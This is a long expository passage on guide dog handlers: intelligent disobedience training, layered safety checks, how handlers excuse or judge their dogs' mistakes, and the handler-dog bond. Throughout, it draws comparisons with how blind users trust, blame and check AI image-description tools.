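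If the dog refuses to leave the kerb, the handler listens again before repeating the command. If the dog stops for a car in the road, the handler praises it by voice only, so that it can keep watching the car, and checks which way they are facing, because backing up may have turned them. If a car is standing on the crossing, Guide Dogs for the Blind tells the handler to wait for it to move rather than send the dog around it. A team that has taken more than a couple of steps should generally keep going, because turning back can confuse the handler, the dog and a driver who expects them to carry on.

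Pilot Dogs, another US school, says in *Traffic Awareness and Safety* that the handler must make sure it is safe to enter the street, and that the dog must take evasive action if a moving car threatens them on the way across.

### Intelligent disobedience

Trainers call a dog's refusal of an unsafe command intelligent disobedience. The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* gives two examples of commands a dog should ignore: to cross against traffic, and to step off the edge of a vacant subway platform.

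In Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, the trainer Pat Miller describes how guide dogs learn to disobey unsafe commands. Trainers first reward the dog for moving forward on command until it does so reliably. They then stand the dog in front of a barrier or ditch, give the same command, and reward the dog before it can take a step. They touch the obstacle and encourage the dog to find a way around it. Training with traffic comes later. Twenty or thirty years before Miller wrote the article in 2021, trainers used harsher methods, such as rapping a cane on an obstacle to alarm the dog, or walking the dog into a moving car. Miller says that many dogs dropped out of those programmes and that far fewer do now.

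A dog's wish to avoid getting hurt might explain some refusals, but not all. A dog can walk under a branch that would hit its handler in the face, so it also has to learn to allow for the handler's height and width.

Dogs at Guide Dogs for the Blind start learning to refuse commands in the third of eight training phases, according to the school's series *Focus on the Phases* (2023). In the fifth, staff drive vehicles out in front of the dog on planned routes, and the dog learns to stop at a safe distance. It then learns to wait, back up or hurry past, depending on what the driver does next, and it practises many times.

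During a test, a sighted instructor who sees a car may stiffen or slow down without meaning to, and the dog might respond to the instructor instead of the car. Instructors at The Seeing Eye therefore wear a blindfold for two tests, one halfway through the dog's training and one on a harder route at the start of the fourth month. A training manager walks close behind. Guide Dogs for the Blind also uses a blindfolded handler for its final traffic test. An electric vehicle pulls out in front of the team, either from a driveway or during a crossing, while an instructor stays within arm's reach.

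These are good tests of whether a dog can stop without help, but they are less informative about how often it will stop for a new handler in poor conditions two years later. None of the schools' descriptions gives a failure rate.

### Two checks on one car

The handler's listening and the dog's watching are two checks on the same danger. In an invented example, a danger is a moment when the handler is at the kerb and a car is coming that could hit the team if they set off. Suppose that the handler fails to notice 1 danger in 50, and the dog fails to stop for 1 in 20. If these failures are independent, meaning that a danger missed by one is no more or less likely to escape the other, the chance that both miss it is

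1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000.

A handler who stops listening and simply says "forward" depends on the dog alone, and the figure rises fifty-fold to 1 in 20, even though the dog is just as careful as before.

The handler would have trouble noticing the change. Out of 10,000 dangers, a handler who listens misses 200, and the dog stops for 190 of those, so 10 get past them both. If the handler never listens, the dog stops for 9,500 and misses 500. The dog now seems to be saving the handler's life all the time, even though more dangers get past it.

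It is a strong assumption that the handler and the dog miss dangers independently. In general, the chance that both miss a danger is the chance that the handler misses it multiplied by the chance that the dog misses a danger the handler has missed. A dog that usually notices dangers may still be poor at noticing the ones the handler misses. The next table compares four situations, still with made-up numbers.

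| Over 10,000 dangers | Handler misses | Dog would miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 200 | 500 | 10 |
| 100 dangers that defeat both | 200 | 500 | 104 |
| Handler does not listen | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Handler listens, but dog has stopped judging traffic | 200 | 5,000 | 100 |

In the second row, the handler and the dog each miss as many dangers as in the first, but there are 100 dangers that both are certain to miss. Among the other 9,900, the handler misses 100 and the dog 400, so by chance they both miss about four. Together they therefore miss about 104, roughly ten times what simple multiplication predicts. At worst, the dog would miss everything the handler misses, so the total would be 200 and the dog's check would add nothing.

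The handler and dog can also both miss a hazard less often than chance would predict, which is the best reason to combine hearing with sight. A slow electric car may be almost silent but in plain view of the dog, and a handler may hear a lorry that a parked van hides from the dog. The Seeing Eye's *Pedestrian Safety* cites a study of insurance claims in which hybrid cars from the model years 2002 to 2010 were up to 20% more likely than conventional versions of the same models to be in crashes that injured pedestrians. US rules require hybrid and electric vehicles made from March 2021 to emit a sound at speeds up to 19 miles per hour, but older ones don't have to.

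A hill or bend can keep the handler from hearing a car and the dog from seeing it, and Pilot Dogs tells handlers not to cross near hills or bends. Rain distorts sound and makes it harder for a driver to stop if the handler and dog both miss the car.

In *Teaching students to recognize and deal with Situations of Uncertainty*, mobility specialists Troisi and Sauerburger (2022) explain why a quiet road may not be clear at crossings without a traffic light or stop sign. If somebody needs seven seconds to cross but can hear cars only when they are five seconds away, a car they can't yet hear could reach them before they finish crossing. Troisi and Sauerburger teach students to compare the time they need to cross with how much warning they get of approaching cars. One student, who needed 13 seconds to cross, noticed an approaching car only three seconds before it arrived, while another car was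 still audible in the distance.

Many people have learnt a simpler rule. Guide Dogs for the Blind teaches that the best time to cross at a stop sign is when all is quiet, and that crossings with no controls "may be safe" when quiet. The two rules are compatible at a small side street, but Troisi and Sauerburger's is safer on a wide or fast road because it accounts for the road's width and the cars' speed.

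In 2010, a blind man and his guide dog died at a crossing outside Philadelphia. An analysis a few weeks later found that a person there could be confident that a quiet road was clear on a Saturday evening, but not on a Friday afternoon. An accessible signal that the man had asked for was a few blocks away. The case shows that a second check doesn't guarantee safety, though it doesn't establish what he or the dog missed.

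A danger that the handler and dog both miss won't always end in a collision, since the dog may still react in the road and the driver may brake. If the driver doesn't stop in time, the chance of death or serious injury depends heavily on the vehicle's speed. Troisi and Sauerburger cite US figures of about 20% below 20 miles per hour and 70% above 46.

Some handlers cannot do the first check well. Some of the people Silverman and colleagues interviewed had hearing loss and said that the dog made up for sounds they missed at crossings. The dog may be especially useful to them, but they also bear more of the consequences when it is wrong. Asking a passer-by or choosing a different crossing makes more sense for them than for a handler who hears well.

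### How a handler can weaken the dog's check

In the last row of the table, the dog has stopped judging traffic even though the handler still listens. Pilot Dogs warns that handlers can cause this by habitually saying "forward" while already stepping into the road, pushing the dog on with the harness or pulling it with the leash. The dog learns that the handler wants an instant response and no longer takes responsibility for whether the road is safe, so its responses to traffic can "easily break down".

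An impatient handler may listen well to the dog and still make it worse at refusing unsafe commands. The team may cross safely a hundred times while this happens. The handler is unlikely to notice, because it is hard to tell whether the dog has stopped refusing or has simply had no reason to refuse.

Pilot Dogs recommends a drill in disobeying unsafe commands, preferably once on every walk. The handler stops at a quiet side road and waits for a car approaching from the left on the near side. Just before it pulls in front of them, the handler says "forward" in the ordinary way but leaves out the usual hand signal, which might alarm the driver. The dog should disobey, and if it does, the handler praises it gently. If it starts to move, the handler checks it with the harness and says, "No, watch!" When the car has gone, the handler reassesses the road and gives the real command.

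The drill can also make some dogs too cautious, so that they begin refusing to leave the kerb when nothing is coming. The handler should then stop the drill for a few days. If a dog refuses too often, its handler learns to urge it on, much as Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms lead people to disregard a machine.

Handlers have to hear a car to stage this drill, so it covers only dangers they have already noticed. The dog gets practice with silent cars, for which it is most needed, only by accident or when a school stages an encounter. Pilot Dogs also forbids handlers to walk into the road to test the dog on traffic in the far lane, which would be dangerous for everybody.

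The school says that most dogs keep their traffic responses well throughout their working lives, but that it is unreasonable to expect a dog to assess traffic accurately and that "a correct response can never be guaranteed." It also says that dogs don't know how dangerous vehicles are. Miller is more impressed by the dog's thinking, but a handler doesn't have to decide who is right. Under either view, a dog could handle a nearby car well, because it has practised that many times, and a fast distant one badly.

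### Learning to rely on a new dog

Most guide dog schools want applicants to travel confidently before they get a dog, so the dog adds to skills the handler already has. According to Silverman and colleagues, common requirements include good orientation and mobility skills, such as using a cane, and at least three routes the person can travel alone.

At The Seeing Eye, first-time students spend three and a half weeks in class, and people returning for another dog spend two and a half. Students begin on streets the dog knows from its training, so it doesn't have to get used to a new handler and a new place at once. The school holds no graduation ceremony because it regards the partnership as still "in its infancy" when the class ends.

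*Becoming a co-operating pair* (Simone, Mondémé and Galatolo, 2025) analyses videos from 2008 and 2009 of two blind trainees and their new dogs at a French school. The adaptation period lasted two weeks, one at the school and one where the trainee lived. In one clip, the trainer told one trainee, Benoite, to say "cross" to her dog, Cookie, and Cookie got up before Benoite had spoken. The dog still responded to the person who had trained it, which is a good reason not to judge a new team by how it performs with the trainer nearby.

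In another clip, the trainee, Catherine, told her dog Cheyenne to walk ahead. The trainer had arranged this so that obeying would take them straight onto a crossing. Cheyenne stopped and sat, and the trainer asked Catherine to give the dog "a big big cuddle". Later, Catherine began praising the dog before the trainer told her to. She was learning to recognise when a stop was good work without seeing the crossing. The three training sessions show what the handlers practise, but not how common such successes are.

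The team has to keep practising after it goes home. Pilot Dogs warns that a dog from a quiet rural area may be out of practice when the team moves to a city. Participants in Silverman and colleagues' study said that dogs need regular walks to keep their skills, although many people now walk less and take more rides. A school told one person that walking roughly three miles a day wasn't enough.

One participant in a study by Lloyd (2008) received a guide dog but chose not to travel with it because they did not trust it to guide them safely. Other handlers ask too much of their dogs too soon. In *The role of trust in binding the perspectives of guide dogs*, Magnus (2014) retells a story from the blind author Tom Sullivan, who pushed his first guide dog, Dinah, past her limits on a run. After a crash with a bicycle, he was lost and did not want to ask for help, so he told Dinah to find home.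 She did, but then refused to work for weeks, and a trainer had to step in.

According to Magnus, a handler's trust rests on two beliefs that are in tension. The first is that the dog has its own needs and perceptions, and the second is that it can learn to carry out the handler's intentions. Sullivan had acted only on the second belief. A handler who does that at a kerb will treat the dog's refusal to cross as a mistake and urge it forward, when it would be more useful to listen again for a car.

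## How handlers explain a dog's mistakes, and how AI users explain theirs

Guide dogs also make mistakes, such as veering towards dropped food, missing doors and walking too fast, and their handlers often excuse them. Excusing a mistake can mean not blaming the guide, staying fond of the guide, or relying on it as much as before. People often do all three together, but only unchanged reliance can be over-trust, and only if the mistake was a sign that the guide is less dependable in that kind of case than they had assumed.

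We can't tell whether somebody trusts a guide too much from how warmly or irritably they react to its mistakes. Suppose a dog pulls its handler off course outside a bakery. The handler might laugh and scratch the dog's ears, but pay closer attention the next time they pass the shop. Another handler might be furious and then walk past the bakery just as carelessly the next day.

### What handlers blame

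For *She's a dog at the end of the day* (2017), Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues interviewed 63 UK handlers by telephone for about twenty minutes each. They asked about a time when the dog had done better than expected, a time when it had been disappointing, and how each had affected the partnership.

Nearly every handler mentioned distractions, such as food, other dogs, people or smells. They often blamed the public for distracting the dog. One said that strangers kept patting the dog and that "if you left him to work there wouldn't be a problem". But the dog has to work in streets full of strangers, and it is less dependable when they pat it, even though they may be to blame.

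Handlers often put excitability down to youth. One, whose dog got overexcited at certain points on its routes, said "she's only newly qualified and she is quite young". This explanation implies that the dog will settle down, and some evidence supports that. *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs* (Caron-Lormier, Harvey and colleagues, 2016) analysed the records of 7,770 UK guide dogs that had retired through old age or left work early because of their behaviour. Most kinds of behaviour problem were less likely to end a dog's career after about two and a half years of work. The exceptions were unwillingness to work and anxiety about the surroundings, which could end it at almost any age. However, the most troublesome dogs may have left by then, so the records don't show that any particular excitable dog will improve.

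The handler quoted in the title of Craigon and colleagues' paper, who said "she's a dog at the end of the day", was talking about a dog that stole socks at home. Handlers don't rely on a guide dog to leave socks alone, so the excuse doesn't show whether this handler trusted the dog too much at a kerb.

Handlers were less relaxed about traffic. They praised safe behaviour near cars most. When a dog was unpredictable there, they attributed it to fear, distraction or being close to home, but these explanations didn't stop them from losing confidence in the dog.

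These interviews probably make handlers sound more contented than they are. Craigon and colleagues recruited handlers from a list of people who had told Guide Dogs, the charity that funded the work, that they were willing to take part in research. All of them had a working dog at the time, so the study missed people whose partnerships had just failed. One researcher took notes instead of recording, to keep the conversations informal, and the paper doesn't report how many people gave each explanation. The interviews also can't show what handlers did the next time they faced the same situation. Someone who blamed the public may have become much more careful in crowds, or not careful at all.

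### Faults a handler can plan for

Inconsistency bothered these handlers more than predictable faults did. One had worried at first about a dog that pulled towards other dogs, but had learnt to control it by voice. Another had a dog that took food whenever it could, so the handler avoided giving it the opportunity. A handler with a less predictable dog said, "If I'm going out I don't know how he's going to behave."

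A single lapse could have a similar effect. Dogs very occasionally seemed unwilling to work. Handlers described these as isolated incidents, but still felt unsure until they regained confidence that it wouldn't happen again. So even if they didn't hold it against the dog, they don't seem to have excused the lapse in a way that would lead to over-trust.

An invented example shows why a predictable fault is easier to manage. A dog pulls off course on six of 100 stretches of pavement. Five of those errors happen on the ten stretches that pass somewhere selling food, so the dog's error rate is 50% near food and about 1% elsewhere. A handler who knows this can be ready for five of the six errors by taking extra care on ten stretches. If the errors were scattered at random, the handler would have to take extra care on about 83 stretches to be ready for five of them on average.

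"Food distracts him" is a useful explanation because the handler can use it to predict where the dog is likely to go wrong and where it isn't. "He has good days and bad days" is much less useful, unless the handler can tell early in a walk which kind of day it is. The food explanation could be wrong. If the dog goes wrong outside a bakery, for example, it may be afraid of something there. But the handler passes food often and feels any pull through the harness, so they should soon notice if the explanation is wrong.

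### When excuses run out

Handlers can also give a dog back. Lloyd, Budge and colleagues questioned 50 people about 118 guide dog partnerships for *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching* (2016). Forty-three of the dogs had gone back to their school before retirement age. Behaviour was the main reason for 26 of these returns, health for 14, and the handler's own circumstances for three. Seventeen of the 26 dogs returned for behaviour went back mainly for problems at work, such as distraction by other dogs, trouble coping or an unsuitable walking speed. The other nine behaved badly at home or in company.

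Of the 26 dogs, 24 had more than one bad habit. This suggests that handlers rarely give up a dog over a single fault, although Lloyd and colleagues recorded only the main reason for each return and couldn't say whether problems had built up over time.

They also asked whether each dog had been a good match.

| Handler's view of the match | Not returned | Returned early |
|---|---|---|
| **Good match** | 67 | 20 |
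| **Mismatch** | 8 | 23 |

Handlers returned about three-quarters of the dogs they considered mismatched. These dogs had worked for just over a year on average, but handlers most often returned them after three months. So when a dog doesn't suit its handler, the handler usually stops excusing its mistakes fairly soon.

Over-trust is most likely among the handlers who kept the eight mismatched dogs. Three of these dogs were their handlers' first, and the handlers had grown attached to them and badly wanted the partnership to work. Another handler had never had a dog before and had nothing to compare it with. The other four dogs were still working, but their handlers were thinking of returning them. Handlers called three more dogs good matches despite thinking them poor guides. These handlers had enough sight to make up for the dog's failings, valued its company, or both.

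A handler can, however, keep a poor guide without relying on it. One with some useful sight who keeps a bad guide for company, and watches the kerbs, has judged the dog correctly. First-time handlers are more worrying because, having never worked with a good dog, they may not realise how many of a poor dog's mistakes are avoidable, and so may not think there is anything to excuse.

Handlers also parted with dogs they were very attached to, including 18 of the 20 that went back despite being good matches. This is weaker evidence of clear judgement than it may seem, because 12 of the 20 had fallen ill, and a handler can accept that a dog is too sick to work without admitting that it guides badly. The school itself withdrew at least two others.

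Three of the 20 returns show more clearly that blame and reliance are separate. Before these handlers took their dogs, the school had warned two of them about distraction and aggression and the third about an ongoing health problem. All three later returned the dog for that problem, but they didn't consider the pairing a mismatch. The warning had removed their grievance, even though they still couldn't tolerate the problem. Other handlers were angry to learn later that a previous handler had returned their dog for a fault nobody had mentioned to them.

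A handler doesn't have to decide alone when a fault has become too serious. At the UK charity, according to Caron-Lormier and colleagues, several staff members decide whether to withdraw a dog, in consultation with its handler. They retrain dogs whose faults they think they can correct, and move others to someone with different needs. Of the 7,770 dogs in the records, 1,305 left work because of their behaviour, most often for anxiety about their surroundings (321), unwillingness (311), or fear or aggression (226). Someone who uses an AI describer at home usually has no instructor to call when it starts making mistakes.

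### Joking about an AI guide

Collins, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Use of a Large Language Model-Powered Guide*, gave 16 blind or low-vision people an AI guide for exploring parks in virtual reality. The guide answered questions, led them to landmarks, and appeared as a dog in one park and a robot in the other. It responded correctly to 63% of requests. Participants gave it short commands and treated it as a tool when they were alone with it. Most became friendlier to it when two researchers joined them, posing as sighted visitors, and seven joked about its mistakes.

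Maritza, who also travels with a real guide dog, asked the virtual one to take the group to a gazebo, without success. "My dog went to sleep," she told the visitors. Then she said she had forgotten to feed it and it was on strike. She kept repeating the command between jokes. Another participant, Aiden, accidentally let go of the button that kept him attached to the guide and explained that the harness had slipped out of his hand.

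Maritza's joke about the software being hungry got her through an awkward moment in front of strangers, but it is weak evidence of how dependable she thought the guide was. Collins and colleagues didn't measure whether people relied on the guide more after joking about it. Their study is a reason for caution about spoken excuses in general, including those that handlers gave Craigon and colleagues by telephone, because people may defend a guide in company and be much stricter with it when they are alone.

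### Blaming the photograph

Blind people who use AI describers sometimes blame themselves when the system fails. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "self-blame bias" in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. When the system failed at something unimportant, participants often blamed their camera work or lighting instead of questioning the model. Sakib and colleagues argue that this protects the model from scrutiny.

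The evidence for this claim is thin. It comes from interviews with six people and consists of a single quotation from one participant, P3, who said, "It's garbage in, garbage out." P3 added that if the lighting or distance is wrong, the system "can't tell me what it is". P3 seems to be describing a failure to identify an object, which a bad photograph may well explain. It is less clear that P3 would take the blame for a confident description of something that wasn't there. Another participant, P2, blamed the system for that kind of error, saying that it made things up "just to give me an answer".

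These six people also did not accept the system's answers uncritically. P3 described challenging its answer that a shirt was red. When P3 asked if it was sure, the system's reply included an apology and changed the colour to maroon. One participant double-checked anything to do with medicine and took three or four pictures from different angles. Another compared the description with the barcode, and P2 would give up and call a human volunteer about money or documents. So self-blame, if it is common, can occur alongside careful checking. To find out whether self-blame leads to over-trust, researchers would have to show people errors with known causes, ask who was at fault, and measure how much they relied on the system afterwards.

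The photograph is often bad. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four AI models on 1,859 pictures of household products taken by blind people. They counted a description as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. GPT-4.1, the best of the four, described 98.5% of products correctly from good photographs and 74.9% from photographs with problems such as blur, bad framing or rotation. For pictures that were both blurred and rotated, the figure was 57.3%. Newer models may do better.

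GPT-4.1 got 295 pictures wrong, and 284 of them were flawed photographs. Someone who blamed the photograph for every error would therefore have been right that it was flawed about 96% of the time. That figure depends on the mix of pictures that Garg and colleagues chose, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens at home. They also included only pictures in which sighted people could still identify the product. Better photographs would probably have prevented many of these errors, but so would a model that could read blurred labels as well as a person can. A user who says "my photo was bad" can be right and still leave out the developer's share of the fault. One of the 86 blind people Garg and colleagues surveyed did blame developers, saying that models are typically "trained by non-disabled people".

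How misleading the explanation is depends on the model. GPT-4.1 rarely made errors on good photographs, but Llama 3.2 and Molmo, the two open models in the test, got more than one in eight of them wrong. A user who believed that a clear picture guarantees a correct answer would trust either of these two too much when the picture was clear.

The main difference for learning is that a handler can test an explanation more easily than an AI user can. A handler who says "food distracts him" finds out at the next bakery whether that was right. An AI user who blames the photograph can take another, but if the second answer sounds as plausible as the first, they may have no way to tell whether the new picture fixed anything. Blaming the photograph also doesn't identify what to change. Only six of Garg and colleagues' 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph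 wasn't good enough when a tool rejected it. One said it was hard to work out whether the trouble was lighting, placement or angle.

Some AI errors are easier to learn. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, interviewed 12 blind people, one of whom never checked the output of text-reading apps because the apps' errors "kind of have patterns". Somebody who has met a misread number before may recognise the same mistake in another line of text, much as a handler knows that a dog pulls towards food. Another participant said that an app sometimes got the name of a canned soup wrong, but "I don't consider it wrong enough to call it wrong." Not counting such errors is harmless if any soup will do, but people who don't count them will overestimate the app when they need to avoid an ingredient.

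Hong and Kacorri then had the same people identify 15 grocery products with an older kind of recognition app, built for the experiment. The participants noticed about half of its errors, and did no better in a second round with the same products. Two rounds with an unfamiliar app gave them little chance to learn which errors it tended to make. Some of the products, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, also came in cans that feel the same, so the participants had no way of knowing about many of the errors and could not have explained them.

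## The bond with a guide dog and its effect on judgement

Most handlers grow very fond of their dogs, and that fondness could make them too ready to follow. But a handler who is close to a dog may also be better at noticing what it is doing. Handlers may also grow fond of their dogs simply because the dogs guide them well, in which case the fondness needn't distort their judgement.

The blind sociologist Rod Michalko wrote *The Two-in-One* (1999) about life with his guide dog, Smokie, and the title refers to the pair of them. Handlers in Finland describe something similar. For *He gives me everything all the time, and I feel bad*, Huopalainen and Satama (2026) interviewed, observed and photographed 13 assistance dog teams, some of which were not guide dog teams. They argue that these dogs give care as well as receive it. Optometry Times' *Research highlights guide dogs' decision-making in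 supporting visually-impaired handlers* (2026) quotes a handler who had trained assistance dogs for 20 years while sighted and was used to dogs obeying. Of getting a guide dog after losing their sight, the handler said, "I had to relinquish control and trust the dog." Another said of life with a dog that "it's hard to say where the human begins and the dog ends."

Huopalainen and Satama think people sometimes have to rely on an assistance dog's judgement more than their own. The example in the University of Turku's *Assistance dogs interpret needs of the person they assist non-verbally* (2026) is a dog that alerts a person with diabetes to a change in blood sugar. That person can confirm the alert with a blood test, but a blind handler whose dog refuses to cross because of a silent car has no equally good way to check.

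A close bond also doesn't let a handler know what the dog is doing when the two aren't touching. At a meeting of people with visual impairments, Satama watched a dog that was supposed to stay on the floor crawl off towards another dog and some interesting smells without its handler noticing.

People can form this bond without having liked dogs beforehand. Glintborg, Trettvik and colleagues (2025), in *Many Pros and a Little Cons*, interviewed six Danes who had worked with their first guide dog for 15 months to four years. One, a "cat person" who had never expected to have a guide dog, was the first to lie down on the floor and cuddle the dogs at a course for applicants. All six were very happy with their dogs and felt safer moving around.

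### In harness and out of it

The harness marks the difference between work and home. A long-time handler writing in The Daily Beast's *How Traveling With a Guide Dog Opens Up a Whole New World* says nobody should pet a guide dog in harness, but admits to sometimes taking the harness off so that strangers can. Some dogs behave very differently without it. In Whelan's *The Complexities of Guide Dog Partnerships* (2016), 13 UK owners described dogs that had stopped working within three years of qualifying. One owner, Madeline, had a dog that was "a really good guide dog" in harness and "absolutely crazy" around the house. Whelan notes that the sociologist Clinton Sanders found the same double relationship between police dogs and their handlers in 1999.

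Handlers value a guide dog's company as well as its work, though they want a dog mainly for travel. Lloyd (2004), in *Exploring the Match between People and their Guide Dogs*, asked 50 handlers in New Zealand what mattered most in having a guide dog, and 70% put travel first. When she asked what they liked best about their favourite or only dog, half named something about its behaviour off duty, such as being wonderful company at home, and 36% something about its work. These answers are compatible, because a person may choose a guide dog over a cane for travel and still prefer one good guide to another for its company.

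One in ten of these handlers volunteered that a dog's company became more important as it neared old age and they travelled less with it. The dog's guiding is also likely to get worse at that age, so if affection ever impairs a handler's judgement, it may well be then.

### What makes a good match

For *An Aid with Soul*, Bender, Matschkowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 guide dog owners, in German, about how well they and their dogs suited each other. Nineteen felt they were a good match. Many pointed to things they had in common, such as friendliness, a similar activity level or a love of water. Others liked how their dogs differed from them. A nervous owner found a calm dog helped them settle, and three said a more active dog got them out of the house.

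Some of the traits that owners liked in their dogs also caused trouble, and could make the dogs harder to work with in a crowded street. One owner described their dog as "friendly, greedy, and likes to swim" and said they shared all three traits. But greed was the everyday problem owners mentioned most often (ten of the 21), and four said their dog was too open to other people.

Fourteen owners in the study by Bender and colleagues described a strong bond with their dog, and all 14 thought the match was good. The five owners who said they felt very secure with their dog were all among these 14. These counts don't show that the bond makes people feel safe, because the researchers didn't ask directly about the bond or security and counted only owners who happened to mention them. Both owners who felt mismatched said the guide work went well, but each had preferred an earlier dog.

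A very close bond can have drawbacks unrelated to guiding. Two owners felt that life would not be worth living without their dog. Bender and colleagues cite research on pets in which moderate attachment brought benefits and extreme attachment was associated with poorer mental health, at least in elderly women.

### When the partnership ends

Handlers usually work with several guide dogs over their lifetime. *The End of the Partnership With a Guide Dog* (Lloyd, Budge and colleagues, 2021) reports on 36 handlers who had experienced the end of 77 partnerships between them. These 36 were among the 50 handlers in Lloyd's thesis and the matching study described earlier, so the three works are not independent evidence.

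Handlers felt extreme grief when 38 of the 77 partnerships ended, and compared it to losing a relative or someone else they loved. They felt relief when 13 ended, all of them poor matches. Guilt was most common after a first partnership. Some felt guilty about giving up the "old" for the "new", and some because a dog had died before it could enjoy retirement. Knowing that the dog was going to a good home helped.

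But when Lloyd and colleagues asked handlers how being without a dog had affected their quality of life, more mentioned losing independent mobility (31 of the 36) than losing a friend or companion (21). Handlers also ranked mobility as the more important loss. Some had let their cane skills decline while they had a dog. After 62 of the 77 endings, handlers were ready to apply for another dog straight away, though a few later wished they had waited.

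Between dogs, Nicole, one of Whelan's interviewees, stopped going anywhere except work, and somebody had to drive her there and lead her in. Aria, who was 66, became depressed at home while she was without a dog and worried that she would lose her confidence for good. Emily disliked her eight-month wait at the time but was later glad of it, because it gave her time to grieve and get ready for the next dog.

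### Comparing the next dog with the last

A handler's bond with their previous dog can also affect how they judge the new one. Lloyd and colleagues could ask about this for 71 of the partnerships that had ended.

| Effect of the old partnership on the next | Endings |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Negative | 19 |
| Positive | 13 |
| Handler made no comparison | 12 |

Where the effect was negative, handlers thought the old dog had been a better guide or less puppy-like, or found that memories of it got in the way of bonding with the new one. This happens often enough with second dogs to have a name, "second dog syndrome". The first dog may have changed the handler's life, which no later dog can do in the same way. Lloyd and colleagues also suspect that handlers forget that the first dog was boisterous when young and made the same mistakes.

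Some of the new dog's mistakes are real. One handler, quoted by Lloyd and colleagues, stepped confidently off the kerb with a second dog, Jack, who crossed diagonally to the wrong corner. Jack later became a conscientious worker.

In Lloyd's thesis, handlers rated their emotional bond at an average of 9.1 out of 10 with first dogs and 7.6 with second dogs. Their ratings of the dog's work and its effect on their mobility fell less, from 8.3 to 7.7. Not everyone had a second dog, so the two groups differ, but handlers' affection seems to have dropped more than their opinion of the guiding.

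A handler who misses the old dog may trust the new one too little. They might urge it on when it refuses to cross, because they think the old dog would have gone. For some handlers, the comparison soon fades. One who has had five dogs told CNIB that meeting a new dog always makes him miss the last one, but only for about two weeks.

Whelan also analysed the UK charity's records of 4,504 partnerships. Owners whose previous partnership had failed were more likely to have another fail, while first-time owners were more likely to succeed. Unfavourable comparisons with earlier dogs might explain part of this, but so might problems with an owner's health, home or neighbourhood that would make the partnership difficult for any dog.

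### The case that affection leads to over-reliance

A few of the handlers Lloyd and colleagues interviewed refused to accept that their dog was getting too old to work. This is the most direct sign that affection might distort judgement, but it was rare, with resentment or denial recorded at only five of the 77 endings. Affection may also have influenced the three first-time handlers described earlier, who kept mismatched dogs partly out of attachment, and two of Bender and colleagues' owners, who hadn't wanted to give up their dogs even when things were going badly.

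Handlers also leave some faults unreported. In Lloyd's thesis, they described problem behaviour in 96 of 118 dogs and didn't tell the school about it in 29 of those cases. They tried to deal with 20 of the 29 themselves and did nothing about the other nine. Handlers who hadn't sought help with a dog's behaviour or health said that the problem was minor or couldn't be fixed, that they preferred to fix it themselves, that they didn't want to be a bother, or that they hoped it would go away. Affection may explain that hope, but nobody gave it as a reason.

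Handlers may also keep a failing dog because giving it up can leave them stuck at home for months. A handler who knows the dog's work is getting worse, but has poor cane skills and no replacement, is in much the same position as the user in the first section who follows a doubtful description because there is nobody to ask. It would help to know whether handlers retire a dog sooner when another is ready. If they do, fear of losing mobility probably explains more of the delay than love does.

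A guide dog's slow decline is also hard to notice. Suppose a team reaches ten kerbs a day, and over a year the dog goes from missing one kerb in 200 to missing one in 100. The handler experiences a miss every 20 days at the start of the year and every ten days at the end. Even a handler with no feelings for the dog could easily overlook this doubling.

Whelan's interviews are evidence against a strong version of the claim. The charity's records gave behaviour as the reason for withdrawing nine of the 13 dogs. Four of the nine owners had got on well with the dog as a pet but had trouble working with it. One said that the bond had been good at first, but in the last few months "I lost trust you know, you can't have that." Seven of the 13 owners had started the withdrawal themselves, often with a lot of guilt, so fondness didn't stop them. But the study only covered dogs that had stopped working,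 so it couldn't have included an owner who loved an unsafe dog too much to give it up.

### The case that it helps

A handler who cares about a dog has more reason to pay attention to it, and the dog may make this easier by staying in physical contact. *Disaster Preparedness among Service Dog Puppy-Raisers (Human Subject Sample)* describes evidence that some dogs with blind handlers learn to do this as a way of communicating. Attachment may also prompt handlers to look for faults in themselves. When Madeline's dog had problems, she wondered whether she was handling him wrongly and asked her husband to follow them and watch. This was a good check because he could see things that she couldn't feel through the harness.

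Dogs may also work better for people they know. *Exploring the Handler-Dog Connection within a University-Based Animal-Assisted Activity* cites a study in which a scent-detection dog took longer to make a find with an unfamiliar handler than with one it was closely bonded to. This design is better than an interview because it changes the handler and measures the dog's work. But a familiar handler also knows the dog's habits, and the dog knows that person's commands, so familiarity could explain the difference without any affection. The study also measured how fast the dog worked, not whether the handler could tell a good alert from a bad one.

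### Or does good guiding create the bond?

In Lloyd's thesis, handlers' ratings of their bond with the dog and of the dog's work had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. The link is strong, but each handler gave both ratings, often years later, so handlers who loved a dog may have remembered everything about it kindly. Handlers may also grow to love dogs that guide well, or dogs may guide better for handlers who love them.

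Handlers' recollections suggest that the bond usually comes before a good working relationship. Those who bonded with a dog recalled that it took about 15 weeks on average, while those who achieved a good working relationship recalled that it took over six months. But a dog can do a lot of promising work before its handler would call the partnership good, and that early work might create the bond.

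Good guiding can't fully explain the bond, because some handlers never bond with a dog that guides well. One told Lloyd about a dog that had guided fairly well and caused no trouble in the house, but could explain the dislike only by saying "we just did not gel." Two mismatched owners in Bender and colleagues' study had a similar experience. And a few of Lloyd's handlers valued the company of dogs they considered poor guides.

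### How to find out

The three explanations predict different things when a dog's guiding gets worse and nobody tells the handler.

| If this is true | Then, as the guiding gets worse |
|---|---|
| The bond causes over-reliance | Closely bonded handlers go on following the dog for longer than others do |
| The bond improves attention | Closely bonded handlers notice sooner and check more |
| Good guiding causes the bond | Handlers feel less close to the dog |

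More than one of these could be true, perhaps for different people or at different stages. We can't tell which from interviews with successful pairs, because they don't cover the moment when the dog makes a mistake and the handler has to decide whether to follow. One handler in the Finnish study could "walk with the dog with my eyes closed", according to Optometry Times. A handler might say that because the dog is excellent, or because they have stopped checking and have been lucky.

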